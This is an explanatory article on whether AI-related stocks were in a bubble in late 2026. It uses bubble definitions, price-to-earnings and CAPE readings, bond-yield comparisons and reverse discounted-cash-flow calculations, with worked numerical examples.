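# Can valuation and spending data show whether AI stocks are in a bubble?

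## What counts as a bubble

In everyday speech, a bubble is a rise in prices that goes too far and then collapses. Since late 2022, commentators have used the word for the shares of companies that build, supply or sell artificial intelligence. These shares have risen steeply, and the largest of the companies are spending amounts that have few precedents. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent about $411 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2025, and by July 2026 they were telling investors to expect between $720 billion and $745 billion for 2026. *AI Bubble*, by the finance professors Landoni and Wang (2025, updated to October 2026), gives both figures.

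On a single day in October 2025, the Bank of England warned of a raised risk of falling share prices, while Goldman Sachs argued that the market was not yet in a bubble. Both could have been right, since prices can be at risk of falling without being in a bubble. Whether a market is in a bubble also depends a good deal on what the word means, and economists use it in at least three ways.

### What a share is worth

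A share is a claim on a slice of a company's future cash. Its owner receives a proportional part of whatever the company pays out, as dividends or by buying back its own shares, and a part of anything that remains if the company closes and has repaid its lenders. The worth today of all that expected cash is the share's fundamental value. A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar now, and a doubtful dollar is worth less than a sure one, so investors shrink each future payment by a discount rate, the yearly return they require for waiting and for bearing risk. Write CF₁ for the cash they expect in one year's time, CF₂ for the year after that, and r for the discount rate. Fundamental value F is then

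F = CF₁ / (1 + r) + CF₂ / (1 + r)² + CF₃ / (1 + r)³ + …

A share that will pay $5 next year, with the payment growing by 5% a year forever, is worth 5 / (0.10 − 0.05), or $100, to investors who require a 10% annual return. About $63 of that comes from payments more than ten years away. If investors require only 9%, the share is worth 5 / (0.09 − 0.05), or $125. It is also worth $125 if they still require 10% but the payments grow by 6%. Nobody can look up the required return or the future growth rate, and in these examples a change of one percentage point in either raises the value by a quarter.

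### Which companies the argument is about

AI stocks are shares in listed companies whose expected profits depend heavily on AI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) argues against a single verdict on all of them, because companies at different points in the supply chain earn money in different ways.

Chips come first in that chain. Nvidia and Broadcom supply the processors and networking, TSMC manufactures advanced chips, ASML makes the machines needed to make them, and Micron makes the fast memory. This part of the chain is already profitable. Wang and Chen cite Nvidia's revenue of $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. The worry is that a few customers account for most of the demand, and that some of them may place duplicate orders during a shortage and cancel later.

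Cloud companies buy AI chips and rent out computing power. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet are the largest, and Meta builds on a similar scale, mostly for its own products. All four were earning large profits from older businesses such as software, shopping and advertising before the boom, so their share prices are only partly a bet on AI. Data-centre developers, utilities and makers of grid equipment support them, and may commit money for decades to buildings full of chips that age in a few years.

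Model developers train the AI systems. Until recently, investors could not buy shares in the leading developers on a stock exchange. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began trading on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is still private and has moved its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The last layer is applications, which are software built on top of the models for particular kinds of work. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026), a statistical study of individual firms, uses Palantir, which sells to companies and governments, as its example. Wang and Chen expect outcomes to vary most in this layer, since some products will become part of how customers work and others are thin wrappers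 around a model that a customer could replace in an afternoon.

### Three definitions

Most economists split an asset's price P into its fundamental value F and a remainder B, so that P = F + B, and call B the bubble. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a review from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, uses this definition instead of the everyday one because it doesn't require the price to rise quickly or ever crash. Under this definition, a share that trades a third above its fundamental value for twenty years counts as a bubble.

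To prove this kind of bubble, an analyst has to estimate F by forecasting cash flows for decades and defending a discount rate. The Chicago review calls this often difficult, "if not downright impossible", even for a house, whose value depends on what people will pay to live on that street in 20, 50 or 100 years. An AI company is surely harder to value than a house. Today's profits can't replace the forecast. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Are We in an AI Bubble?*, finance professor Ben Charoenwong judges prices against what future fundamentals can realistically deliver, so a price far above what current earnings support may still be fair.

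Anthropic's first day of trading shows how imprecise estimates of fundamental value can be. The company sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and traded near $95 by mid-afternoon. Unless investors learned something that day about Anthropic's next few decades, at most one of those prices can have equalled its fundamental value, and nobody can say which. A commentator quoted by CBS News attributed the swings partly to "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profits.

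The second definition concerns the buyers' reasons. Joseph Stiglitz gave it in 1990, and Wang and Chen restate it. A price contains a bubble if it is high today because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow, and fundamentals do not account for it. Buying for this reason can be reasonable. Econlib's *What Are Bubbles?* imagines someone who is sure they can resell a share for $100 in six months. It makes sense for that person to buy it for less than that, whatever they think of the company.

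A little algebra shows what has to happen for this to continue. A buyer who requires a return r will pay P today only if next year's dividend and next year's price together come to (1 + r) × P. Fundamental value obeys the same rule by construction. Subtract one equation from the other and the dividend cancels, which leaves

B next year = (1 + r) × B today.

So the bubble has to grow at the rate of return that investors require. If the share worth $100 trades at $120, then over the next year it pays its $5 dividend, its fundamental value grows to $105, and the bubble grows from $20 to $22, so the price rises to $127. The holder has made $12 on $120, which is the required 10%. After ten years the bubble is about $52 of a $215 price, or nearly a quarter, up from a sixth.

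A share can trade above F when traders have different information or beliefs, because each can expect to sell to someone more optimistic. The Chicago review sets out a proof that this can't happen if all traders share the same information and beliefs and know the final date on which the share can trade. No sensible person would pay more than F on that date, so nobody would the day before, and so on back to the present. The market for AI shares seems much more like one in which traders differ.

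Proving a resale bubble takes evidence about holders' motives, specifically whether they would still pay the price if they had to keep the share for good. A price chart doesn't show this. Shiller (2014), who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, also defines bubbles by motives, but gives psychology a larger role. In his definition, news of rising prices stirs enthusiasm, which spreads from person to person along with stories that might justify the rise.

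Eugene Fama, who shared that prize with him, dislikes the word "bubble". His Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (Fama, 2013), took the common usage to mean "an irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". To show that a decline is predictable, somebody has to state a rule in advance, apply it to every steep rise, including those that people have forgotten, and show that the shares it picks out go on to fall. Steep rises alone are not enough, because some continue. Health-care shares in the United States more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by over 65% a year for three more years. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) report this case in *Bubbles for Fama*, a response to his argument, and find that 21 of 40 such industry booms ended in a crash within two years.

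The same share can be a bubble under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose the $20 bubble above has a one-in-ten chance of bursting each year. To keep buyers interested, it must grow to about $24.40 over the next year if it survives. The holder then has a 90% chance of gaining 12% and a 10% chance of losing about 8%, which averages 10%, the same as on a fairly priced share. This is a bubble by the measure P = F + B and by Stiglitz's definition, but not by Fama's, since nobody can predict a fall. Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, argues that Fama's evidence that price declines are unpredictable cannot rule out bubbles that rational investors knowingly hold. Engsted looks instead for a fourth, purely statistical sign, explosive price behaviour, in which a price grows faster than a random walk would. Engsted also notes that, in theory, a pure rational bubble must have been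 present since the share first traded and cannot start again once it has burst completely.

### Why every test is two tests

Suppose the share that pays $5 next year now trades at $125. One analyst assumes 5% growth and a 10% discount rate, values the share at $100, and concludes that the other $25 is a bubble. A second analyst also assumes 5% growth but uses a 9% discount rate, and finds the price fair. So does a third, who keeps the 10% rate but expects 6% growth. All three use the same accounts. The $25 gap could mean that the price is too high or that the first analyst's assumptions are wrong, and the gap alone cannot show which.

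Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. Its best-known statement is in Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1991), which says that market efficiency "per se is not testable". Prices in an efficient market fully reflect the available information, and testing whether they do requires a model of what the correct price would be. The problem is worse for bubbles than for most things because the return that investors require can itself change. If it falls from 10% to 9% during a confident year and returns to 10% in a nervous one, our share rises from $100 to $125 and then falls back to $100. On a chart, this looks like a small bubble forming and bursting, even though the price equalled fundamental value throughout. Fama concluded that irrational bubbles are indistinguishable from rational changes in expected returns.

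Wang and Chen argue that if an AI share looks expensive, the market may have made a mistake, or the analyst may have misjudged the risk or left out businesses that the company could yet enter. Charoenwong similarly notes that investors' errors are hard to tell from a greater appetite for risk. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes the rise in AI-related shares partly to good earnings news, which raises F. It also finds valuations more stretched on some measures, which may or may not mean that B has grown.

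The problem applies to both sides, since someone who insists that AI shares are fairly priced relies on a model of value as much as someone who calls them a bubble. Fama leaned towards the rational reading of the evidence he reviewed, but he granted that existing tests did not establish it and probably never could. Some prices can still be challenged. At $500, our share would need growth to stay within one percentage point of the discount rate for ever. An analyst who thinks that absurd has an argument, but it rests on judgements about growth and required returns, not on the price alone.

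### Expensive shares and wasteful spending

People who warn of an AI bubble often mean that companies are building too many data centres. This is overinvestment, or spending on capacity that will not earn its cost of capital, the return required by those who fund it. Landoni and Wang insist on separating this from the claim that shares are overpriced. For example, suppose a company worth $500 billion, including $100 billion in cash, spends that cash on data centres. If the future cash from the data centres is worth $130 billion today, the company is now worth $530 billion. If it is worth only $70 billion, the company is worth $470 billion.

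| | Data centres worth $130 billion | Data centres worth $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Market price equals fundamental value** | Neither problem: worth $530 billion, priced at $530 billion | Overinvestment only: worth $470 billion, priced at $470 billion |
| **Market price above fundamental value** | Overpricing only: worth $530 billion, priced at $700 billion | Both: worth $470 billion, priced at $700 billion |

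In the top right-hand cell, investors see that a company is wasting money and mark its shares down to match, so anyone who buys afterwards pays a fair price for a badly run company. Something like this may happen occasionally. Lin Shen, another contributor to the INSEAD Knowledge piece, reports that Alphabet's shares fell at once when the company announced plans to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. Landoni and Wang think it plausible that technology shares are expensive despite investors' doubts about the spending. In the bottom left-hand cell, every data centre pays for itself, but shareholders still lose because their shares cost more than any achievable success could justify.

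Overpricing and wasteful spending can feed each other. The Chicago review points out that a price above fundamentals can encourage people to create assets that cost more than they are worth. Waste can also lead to overpricing, because a cloud company's wasted money is a chip maker's revenue. While the waste lasts, it props up the chip maker's profits, and an analyst who projects those profits forward will overestimate what the chip maker is worth. Finding one problem is therefore a reason to check for the other, but it does not show that the other exists.

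AI stocks could be in a bubble even if the technology succeeds. Wang and Chen note that the gains from AI may go mostly to the customers who use it, so AI could transform the economy while its suppliers' shares turn out to have been overpriced.

### What a crash proves

Under the strictest definition, a bubble is a price above fundamental value, so a later collapse does not prove there was one. Ignoring risk and the passage of time, a firm with a 10% chance of being worth $1,000 and a 90% chance of being worth nothing has a fundamental value of $100. Investors who buy it at $100 are not overpaying, even though there is a 90% chance that it will collapse and be called a bubble. If enthusiasm pushes the price to $200, the firm is in a bubble, even though buyers still have a 10% chance of getting back five times what they paid.

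*Rational Exuberance and Asset Bubbles* (2023) compares Nikola and Tesla, two electric vehicle makers whose shares both soared when the companies were young. Nikola's shares collapsed on news that the company was overvalued. Tesla became one of the biggest car makers in the United States, and hardly anyone now describes its early price as a bubble. Tesla may have been a bargain and Nikola a fraud on hopeful investors, or both prices may have been reasonable bets, only one of which succeeded. The outcomes alone cannot show which explanation is right. Fama made a similar point in a 2010 interview that Econlib quotes, calling most bubbles "twenty-twenty hindsight". He said that people who call prices too high become famous when they are right, and everyone ignores them when they are wrong.

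Even the complete histories of twenty such firms would do little to settle whether their price was fair. Suppose each trades at $100, and a sceptic thinks the true chance of success is 5%, which would make each worth $50. If the $100 price is fair, the chance of success is 10% and two successes are the most likely result, but there is a 39% chance of one or none. If the sceptic is right, there is still a 26% chance of two or more.

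That calculation also assumes that the firms succeed or fail independently, but AI companies sell to one another and depend on the same technology finding paying customers. If the technology disappoints, most of them will fall together, so a hundred collapsing share prices would be closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. Before the outcome is known, people can dispute the 10% chance of a large success, given the information available at the time, and the $1,000 in cash it would bring shareholders.

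## What price-to-earnings ratios show

Few people who buy a share forecast its company's cash for the next fifty years. Most take a shortcut and divide the price by earnings per share, which is the company's profit divided by its number of shares. Take the share that will pay $5 next year, and suppose the company behind it will earn $6.25 a share and pay out 80% of that. At $100 the share costs 16 times next year's earnings, and at $125 it costs 20 times. If earnings grow at a steady rate g and investors require a return r, then

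price / next year's earnings = fraction of earnings paid out / (r − g)

With a required return of 10% and growth of 5%, the price-to-earnings ratio is 0.80 / (0.10 − 0.05), or 16. The shortcut avoids forecasting, but it depends on the same assumptions about growth and required returns.

### Which earnings to divide by

The trailing ratio uses profits from the past twelve months. Companies have already published these, so the ratio needs no forecast, but today's buyer gets none of that money, and one large write-off can distort the figure. The forward ratio uses the profits analysts expect over the next twelve months. It includes one year of expected growth but not growth in later years, and its accuracy depends on the analysts' estimates.

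Robert Shiller's cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, or CAPE, smooths out booms and recessions by dividing the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. In June 2021, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, stood at 4,239 and Shiller's average was $114 a share, for a ratio of 37.2 (Fortune, 2021). The midpoint of a ten-year average lies five years back, so CAPE leaves out much of the growth since then. If profits move to a permanently higher level, shares will look expensive on CAPE for years, until the old profits drop out of the average.

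### The readings in late 2026

The S&P 500's forward ratio has fallen a lot since 29 October 2025, when it was 23.1, according to John Butters, senior earnings analyst at the data company FactSet. Landoni and Wang give 19.0 for 16 October 2026, slightly below the five-year average of 19.8 and the ten-year average of 19.1. By 5 November it was 17.7, the lowest since November 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). The fifteen-year average is 17.6.

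The S&P 500 traded at about 17.1 times expected 2027 earnings in early December. It closed at 7,297 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Analysts expect its companies to earn $427.70 per index share in 2027, according to FactSet data in MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026).

CAPE has fallen only slightly since June and remains far above its long-run average of 17.45. It was 41.43 on 12 June in Multpl's *Shiller PE Ratio* (2026). In *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (2026), Leger put it at 40.3 on data to early September and noted that it had not been so high since late 1999, when it reached 44.2. It was 41.07 on 1 October in Landoni and Wang's article. The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), an article on an AI-assisted site, gives 38.91 for 6 November, a number taken from Multpl.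 Adjusting that figure for the index's later fall gives about 38.5 on 4 December.

The trailing ratio lies between the two. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) for 4 September forecast a third straight quarter of earnings growth above 25% from a year earlier. If 2026 earnings are about 30% above the $268.30 that analysts expected for 2025, they will be near $350, and the index now trades at roughly 21 times that.

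Nvidia, the company most closely associated with the boom, looks cheaper than the market did during the dot-com bubble. Landoni and Wang put its forward ratio at about 18 on 19 October. The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not* gave a forward ratio of about 41 earlier in 2026. That is probably a mislabelled trailing ratio, because 41 times the annual net income the article gives for Nvidia, $120 billion, is $4.9 trillion, roughly what the company was worth. Both ratios are far below that of Cisco, the network-equipment maker whose shares cost over 200 times trailing earnings at one point in 2000.

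### Why the two ratios disagree

Both ratios divide the same price by a measure of earnings, so dividing one by the other cancels the price and compares the two earnings figures. In October, 41 divided by 19 was about 2.2, meaning analysts expected the next year's profits to be about 2.2 times the average of the past ten years, after inflation. The early November ratios correspond to expected earnings of about $417 a share and a ten-year average of about $190.

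| Date | Forward ratio | CAPE | CAPE ÷ forward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-com peaks | above 24 | 44.2 | about 1.8 |
| October–November 2025 | 23.1 | 39.2 | 1.7 |
| June 2026 | about 21 | 41.4 | 2.0 |
| September 2026 | 19.5 | 40.3 | 2.1 |
| October 2026 | 19.0 | 41.1 | 2.2 |
| Early November 2026 | 17.7 | 38.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 December 2026 (estimates) | 17.1 | 38.5 | 2.3 |

Some gap is normal, because profits usually grow. If real earnings rose by a steady 3% a year, next year's would be about 1.2 times the ten-year average. For next year's to be 2.2 times the average, earnings would have to grow steadily by nearly 18% a year for a decade. The actual growth looks more like a jump. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) for 24 July reports that second-quarter earnings were 37.9% higher than a year before, the fastest growth since 2021.

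A small part of the gap between the current CAPE and its long-run average comes from delayed data. Early Retirement Now's *building a better cape ratio* (2022) found that Shiller's published series then lacked the latest six months of earnings because companies report late. Leaving those months out in effect assumes that their earnings were no better than the average of the rest. If the latest six months are also missing today, and companies earned twice the average in them, including them would lower a CAPE of 41 to about 39, which is still more than double the long-run average.

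The choice of ratio also changes the explanation for the rise in share prices. Investing.com's *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says* (2026) describes a June note in which John Higgins, chief economic adviser at the consultancy Capital Economics, compared two ratios. He attributed just over two-thirds of the S&P 500's gain since early 2023 to a rise in CAPE, meaning that investors were paying more for each dollar of long-run average earnings. A rise in the ratio based on profits expected three years ahead accounted for only about 13% of the gain. That ratio stood near 17, against more than 22 at the dot-com peak. Higgins gave more weight to CAPE, partly because he doubted that recent earnings growth could last.

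Ed Yardeni, a veteran Wall Street strategist, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. In *US MARKETS CALL* (2026), he described an "earnings-led bull market" in which valuations were falling while earnings soared. His firm's figures, in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026), show that forward earnings rose 31% between the start of the year and 21 October, while the index rose 13.3%. On that evidence, investors in 2026 have been paying less for each dollar of expected profit. Yardeni's case and Higgins's doubts both depend on whether companies will keep earning more than $400 a share.

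### Profits at a peak

Price-to-earnings ratios can mislead when applied to makers of memory chips. One company's memory chips can usually replace another's, and a new factory takes years to build, so prices and profits soar in a shortage and collapse when the new factories open. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical. Suppose a company earns an average of $5 a share over five years and each share is worth a steady $75, or 15 times that average.

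| Year | Earnings per share | Share price | Price ÷ that year's earnings | Price ÷ average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $60 | 30 | 12 |
| 2 | $6 | $75 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 3 | $12 | $90 | 7.5 | 18 |
| 4 | $5 | $70 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | $0 | $55 | none | 11 |

Based on a single year's earnings, the share looks cheapest in year 3, when it is overpriced by a fifth, and most expensive in year 1, when it is underpriced. A forward ratio helps only if analysts predict the turn in earnings. Dividing the price by average earnings, a smaller-scale version of Shiller's method, ranks the years correctly. But if AI has permanently raised demand and the company will now earn an average of $10 a share, $90 is a low price in year 3 and the averaged ratio is misleading. Micron's shareholders face this problem today, and no ratio based on past and expected profits can show whether the increase in demand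 is permanent.

Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio also depends on profits that may not last. A chip maker books the full sale at once, while the customer spreads the cost over several years, so a burst of data-centre building raises their combined reported profits at first and lowers them later. If Nvidia's customers cut their orders and its profits came in at half the expected level, a share bought at 18 times expected earnings would turn out to have cost 36 times actual earnings.

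Some evidence suggests that profits across the market are near a peak. FactSet found that S&P 500 companies' net profit margin in the third quarter was the second highest in more than 15 years. The Substack writer colmjoshea points out in *The 2026 Stock Market Bubble* that US corporate profits have grown from about 8.5% of GDP to 13% over two decades. A return to 8.5% would cut profits by about a third and raise a forward ratio of 17 to 26. But because the rise took twenty years, most of it can't be the top of an ordinary business cycle, and some of it may be permanent.

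A smaller shortfall in profits would also make the index look expensive. In October 2025, analysts expected it to earn $304.88 a share in 2026. They now expect $427.70 for 2027. If profits settled at $304.88 a share instead, the index's current price would be 24 times earnings, about where the forward ratio peaked in the dot-com boom.

Analysts tend to be too optimistic a year ahead, as MarketWatch notes, but this year they have mostly been too cautious. At the end of June they expected second-quarter earnings growth of 23.2%, but FactSet's July tally put it at 37.9%. The margin has since shrunk, with third-quarter earnings beating estimates by only 2.7%, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

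Forward price-to-earnings ratios can also mislead because share prices react to bad news within minutes, while analysts often take weeks to revise their earnings estimates. On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell by 7.8% after a report that the company would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Technology shares fell by more than 3.8% as investors also worried about OpenAI's flat revenue. Their forward ratios fell almost automatically that day, whether or not the shares had become better value.

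### Firms with little profit

A young company presents the opposite difficulty. Suppose a company earns $1 a share, costs $80 a share and may earn $10 a share in five years. If investors then pay 16 times earnings, the share will sell for $160. That is worth about $91 today to someone who requires a 12% annual return, so $80 is a good price. If earnings reach only $4, the share is worth about $36 today. The ratio is 80 in both cases because it mostly reflects how little the company earns now, and it gives almost no indication of which outcome is more likely.

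Price-to-earnings ratios are harder to interpret for AI developers because companies generally count research as a cost in the year they pay for it, even if the results bring in money for a decade. A developer could lower its ratio by cancelling its next model, even though doing so might leave shareholders worse off.

A company that loses money has no price-to-earnings ratio. The Next Web cites a valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI, which has never made a profit. Investors often divide such a company's valuation by its revenue instead. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, so the same valuation would be 17 times revenue. The S&P 500 trades at the same multiple of expected profit, so OpenAI would match it only if all its revenue were profit. Price-to-revenue ratios leave out costs, which are the most disputed figure for a company that spends so much on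 computing. Price-to-earnings ratios are least useful for the few AI companies without meaningful earnings, which are also the ones for which a bubble is easiest to imagine.

### Shares against government bonds

Investors can buy US government bonds instead of shares, so a price-to-earnings ratio that was reasonable when bonds paid little may be too high when they pay more. The usual comparison is between the bond yield and the earnings yield, which is expected earnings divided by price. At a ratio of 17.1, the earnings yield is about 5.9%. The ten-year Treasury yield on 4 December was 5.02%, so shares offered about 0.8 percentage points more than a bond with practically no risk of default. The Culled Criterion calculated almost the same gap for early November and treated it as thin compensation for the risk.

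The comparison is rough because most Treasury bonds pay fixed dollar amounts, which inflation erodes, while companies can raise their prices, so profits tend to keep up. The $100 share at the start of this section has an earnings yield of 6.25%, but its buyer expects a 10% return because the payments grow. Higgins uses a fairer measure, the excess CAPE yield, which subtracts the bond yield after inflation from the inverse of CAPE. At a CAPE of 38.5, the inverse is 2.6%. If investors expect inflation of 2.5%, the bond yields 2.5% after inflation, leaving an excess yield of about 0.1%. Higgins took the June reading as a sign of below-average stock returns relative to Treasuries over the coming decade, a forecast that depends on CAPE's past record.

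Rising bond yields may also explain the fall in the forward ratio. In late October 2025, when the ratio was 23.1, ten-year Treasuries yielded about 4.1%, and that yield has since risen by 0.9 of a percentage point. If companies pay out 80% of earnings, expected growth has not changed, and the return investors require from shares has risen as much as the bond yield, the formula at the start of the section lowers the ratio to about 18.3. That accounts for most of the fall to 17.1 without any change in investors' views on AI. The effect would be smaller if yields rose because investors expect more inflation, since profits should then grow faster in dollars too. Even so, a forward ratio below its ten-year average is weak evidence that shares have become cheap, because bonds paid much less for most of those ten years.

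### The index and its largest members

The ten largest companies made up roughly 40% of the S&P 500 at the start of 2026, according to Ren and Reinicke (2026) in *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?*, compared with about 27% at the dot-com peak, by The Next Web's count. Concentration alone does not show that stocks are overpriced. Market historian Paul Marsh told Ren and Reinicke that the leading shares were about as dominant in the 1930s and 1960s, and that railways made up 63% of the US market's value in 1900.

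When a few companies make up much of the index, its price-to-earnings ratio is hard to interpret. Suppose $40 of a $100 investment in the index goes to the ten largest companies. If those trade at 24 times expected earnings and the others at 15, the $100 buys $5.67 of expected earnings, a ratio of 17.6. If the ten largest trade at 15 and the others at 20, the ratio is also 17.6. The index's ratio alone therefore can't show whether the largest companies are more expensive than the rest.

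Landoni and Wang reported in November 2025 that the S&P 500 without Big Tech had even more extreme multiples on some measures, which would mean that enthusiasm for AI could not fully explain high prices. The evidence partly supports this claim. In October 2025, industrial and consumer companies were far above their own 25-year averages, according to the sector figures in Butters's article. But technology had a higher forward ratio than the rest of the market. The Next Web puts the sector at about 30 in the first half of 2026, when the whole index was at about 21. If technology made up 37% of the market, Marsh's figure for the end of 2024, the rest was at about 18.

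Forward ratios have probably fallen since then. Morningstar's *Stocks in this sector of the S&P 500 are getting more attractive* (2026) found in May that earnings estimates had risen faster than share prices in most of the index's 11 sectors. The whole index's forward ratio is now slightly below its fifteen-year average, so Big Tech and the rest of the index are unlikely to both be far above their usual ratios. The market still looks very expensive on CAPE. That measure may lead to a different conclusion about the companies outside Big Tech, but the index-wide figure can't be split up to check.

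Profit growth has also spread. In October, analysts expected fourth-quarter earnings to grow by 23.6% at the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) and by 30.6% at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, according to EconoTimes' *FactSet Sees S&P 500's Other 493 Outpacing Magnificent Seven in Q4 Earnings* (2026). FactSet later found that earnings at the 493 had already grown faster in the third quarter. AI affects this group too, because it includes Broadcom, Micron and Oracle, whose customers are building the data centres.

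## The growth that a share price implies

A forward price-to-earnings ratio covers only the next twelve months of earnings, and most of what a shareholder pays for comes later. To account for those later years, analysts can use a reverse discounted cash flow calculation. They take the share price as given and solve for the growth rate that would make it fair, which reverses the usual method of forecasting growth to find a fair price. People can then compare that growth rate with history and with the size of the economy.

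### Solving for growth

Suppose a company produced $1 of free cash flow per share last year, meaning cash from operations left after capital spending, and its shares cost $30. Investors require a return of 9% a year. Cash flow will grow at an unknown rate g for ten years and at 3% a year after that, since no company can outgrow the economy for ever. If the price is fair, then

30 = (1 + g) / 1.09 + (1 + g)² / 1.09² + … + (1 + g)¹⁰ / 1.09¹⁰ + L

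where L is today's value of all the cash from year eleven onwards:

L = (1 + g)¹⁰ × 1.03 / (0.09 − 0.03) / 1.09¹⁰

The equation cannot be solved for g algebraically, so analysts find it by trial and error. Growth of 5% gives a value of $20, and growth of 10% gives $29.33. Growth of 10.3% matches the share price, which means that by year ten the company must produce $2.67 of cash flow for every dollar it produces today. If investors require a return of only 8%, growth of 7.7% is enough, and year-ten cash flow needs to reach only $2.11.

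| Price ÷ free cash flow | Growth needed at an 8% required return | At 9% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| 30 | 7.7% | 10.3% | 12.6% |
| 50 | 14.3% | 17.0% | 19.5% |

At a price of $30, each extra percentage point of required return raises the growth needed to justify the price by about two and a half points. An analyst who doesn't know whether investors require 8% or 10% therefore can't tell whether the price implies growth of 8% or 13%. Many companies sustain 8% growth for a decade, but few sustain 13%.

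A share's value also depends heavily on the distant future. In the 9% example, $19.33 of the $30 comes from cash after year ten. If growth then settles at 4% instead of 3%, the growth needed in the first decade is only 8.7% a year. The US market as a whole depends even more on the distant future. In the Reuters article *AI disruption puts focus on long-term value of US equities*, Siddarth S reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 75% of the S&P 500's value lies beyond the next ten years, a proportion close to a 25-year high.

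For AI companies, even the starting cash flow is open to dispute. A hypothetical cloud company worth $1.5 trillion takes in $100 billion from operations and spends $70 billion of it on data centres. It trades at 50 times free cash flow and needs 17% growth to justify its price. If only $30 billion of the spending maintains the existing business, an optimist can count the other $40 billion as voluntary investment. Free cash flow is then $70 billion, and 6% growth is enough. But this calculation leaves out the spending that is supposed to produce the growth. Chip makers have the opposite problem, because today's cash flow may be unusually high. If a third of it is temporary, a share at 30 times current cash flow trades at 45 times normal cash flow, and the growth needed rises from 10.3% to 15.6%.

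### Estimates for the market

A dividend discount model is a simpler version of the same idea. Its most basic form is the steady-growth formula that valued the $100 share, rearranged so that the implied growth rate equals the required return minus the dividend yield. If a share has a dividend yield of 1% and buyers require a 9% return, its price implies growth of 8% a year.

Goldman Sachs used such a model in its October 2025 report on whether stocks were in a bubble. Joseph's *Goldman doesn’t see an AI bubble, but the pattern does look…familiar* (2025) reports implied long-term nominal growth of about 8%, compared with more than 10% in the dot-com bubble. Landoni and Wang describe Goldman's estimate as implausibly high, though still below the extremes of 2000 and of the "Nifty Fifty", the large-company shares that investors favoured in the 1960s and early 1970s. Goldman's public summary,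 *Why Global Stocks Are Not Yet in a Bubble* (2025), called technology valuations stretched but "not yet at levels consistent with historical bubbles".

Total profits cannot grow at 8% a year for ever. US corporate profits are about 13% of GDP, and if they grew at 8% a year in an economy growing at 4%, they would exceed GDP in about 54 years. Dividends per share can grow faster than total profits because companies buy back their own shares, which divides the same profits among fewer shares. Suppose the S&P 500 trades at 17.1 times expected earnings and its companies return 80% of their profits, a yield of 4.7%. If investors require a 9% return, that price implies total profits growing at 4.3% a year, about as fast as the economy. If 1% of the yield comes as dividends and 3.7% as buybacks, dividends per share must grow at 8%. The same price can therefore seem to require implausible or ordinary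 growth, depending on whether the model counts buybacks. Selling new shares to fund data centres has the opposite effect to buybacks, because it divides profits among more shares.

Goldman's strategists updated their work in August 2026 and found that implied growth for technology shares had kept rising but was still below its dot-com peaks, according to Investing.com's *Goldman: The real AI risk is an earnings bubble, not valuations* (2026). However, the ten-year growth rate of the sector's earnings had risen well above its 2000 peak. The strategists concluded that technology shares did not appear to be in a valuation bubble but that there "may be an earnings bubble".

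Higher bond yields may explain some of the rise in implied growth, as they may explain the fall in the forward ratio. If the return investors want from shares has risen by the same 0.9 of a percentage point, and dividend yields haven't changed, implied growth has risen from 8% to almost 9%. Or investors may have accepted a smaller premium over bonds, in which case their growth expectations haven't changed.

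Matt Phillips, a journalist at Sherwood News, points out in *Goldman Sachs on bubble speculation* that banks like Goldman sell securities, and that their analysts rarely keep their jobs for long after predicting a bubble. This is a reason for caution about all such figures, and it may have influenced the 2025 verdict. It also makes the August 2026 warning more telling, because the warning ran against the bank's interest.

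The same August note says that the five largest US companies' forward price-to-earnings ratio was only marginally above that of the other 495. If required returns and payouts are similar, investors are paying for about the same growth after next year in both groups. Goldman Sachs' *Are Technology Stocks Cheap Now?* (2026) reported in April that the technology sector's valuation relative to expected growth had fallen below the global market's. On both measures, an investor in the giants mostly has to believe that their current profits will last.

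### Estimates for single companies

Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, calculates the revenue that a company's market value implies instead of the growth. *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues* (Damodaran, 2025) starts with Nvidia at a market value of $5 trillion and assumes a required return of 9%, long-run growth of 4%, and a net profit margin that stays at 53%. Each dollar of yearly revenue then supports a little over $10 of market value, so Nvidia would need revenue of about $483 billion immediately. If Nvidia takes five years to reach the revenue it needs, shareholders must still earn 9% a year in the meantime. They receive 2% a year in cash, so the company's value has to grow by 7% a year, to about $7 trillion, which raises the revenue needed to $678 billion.

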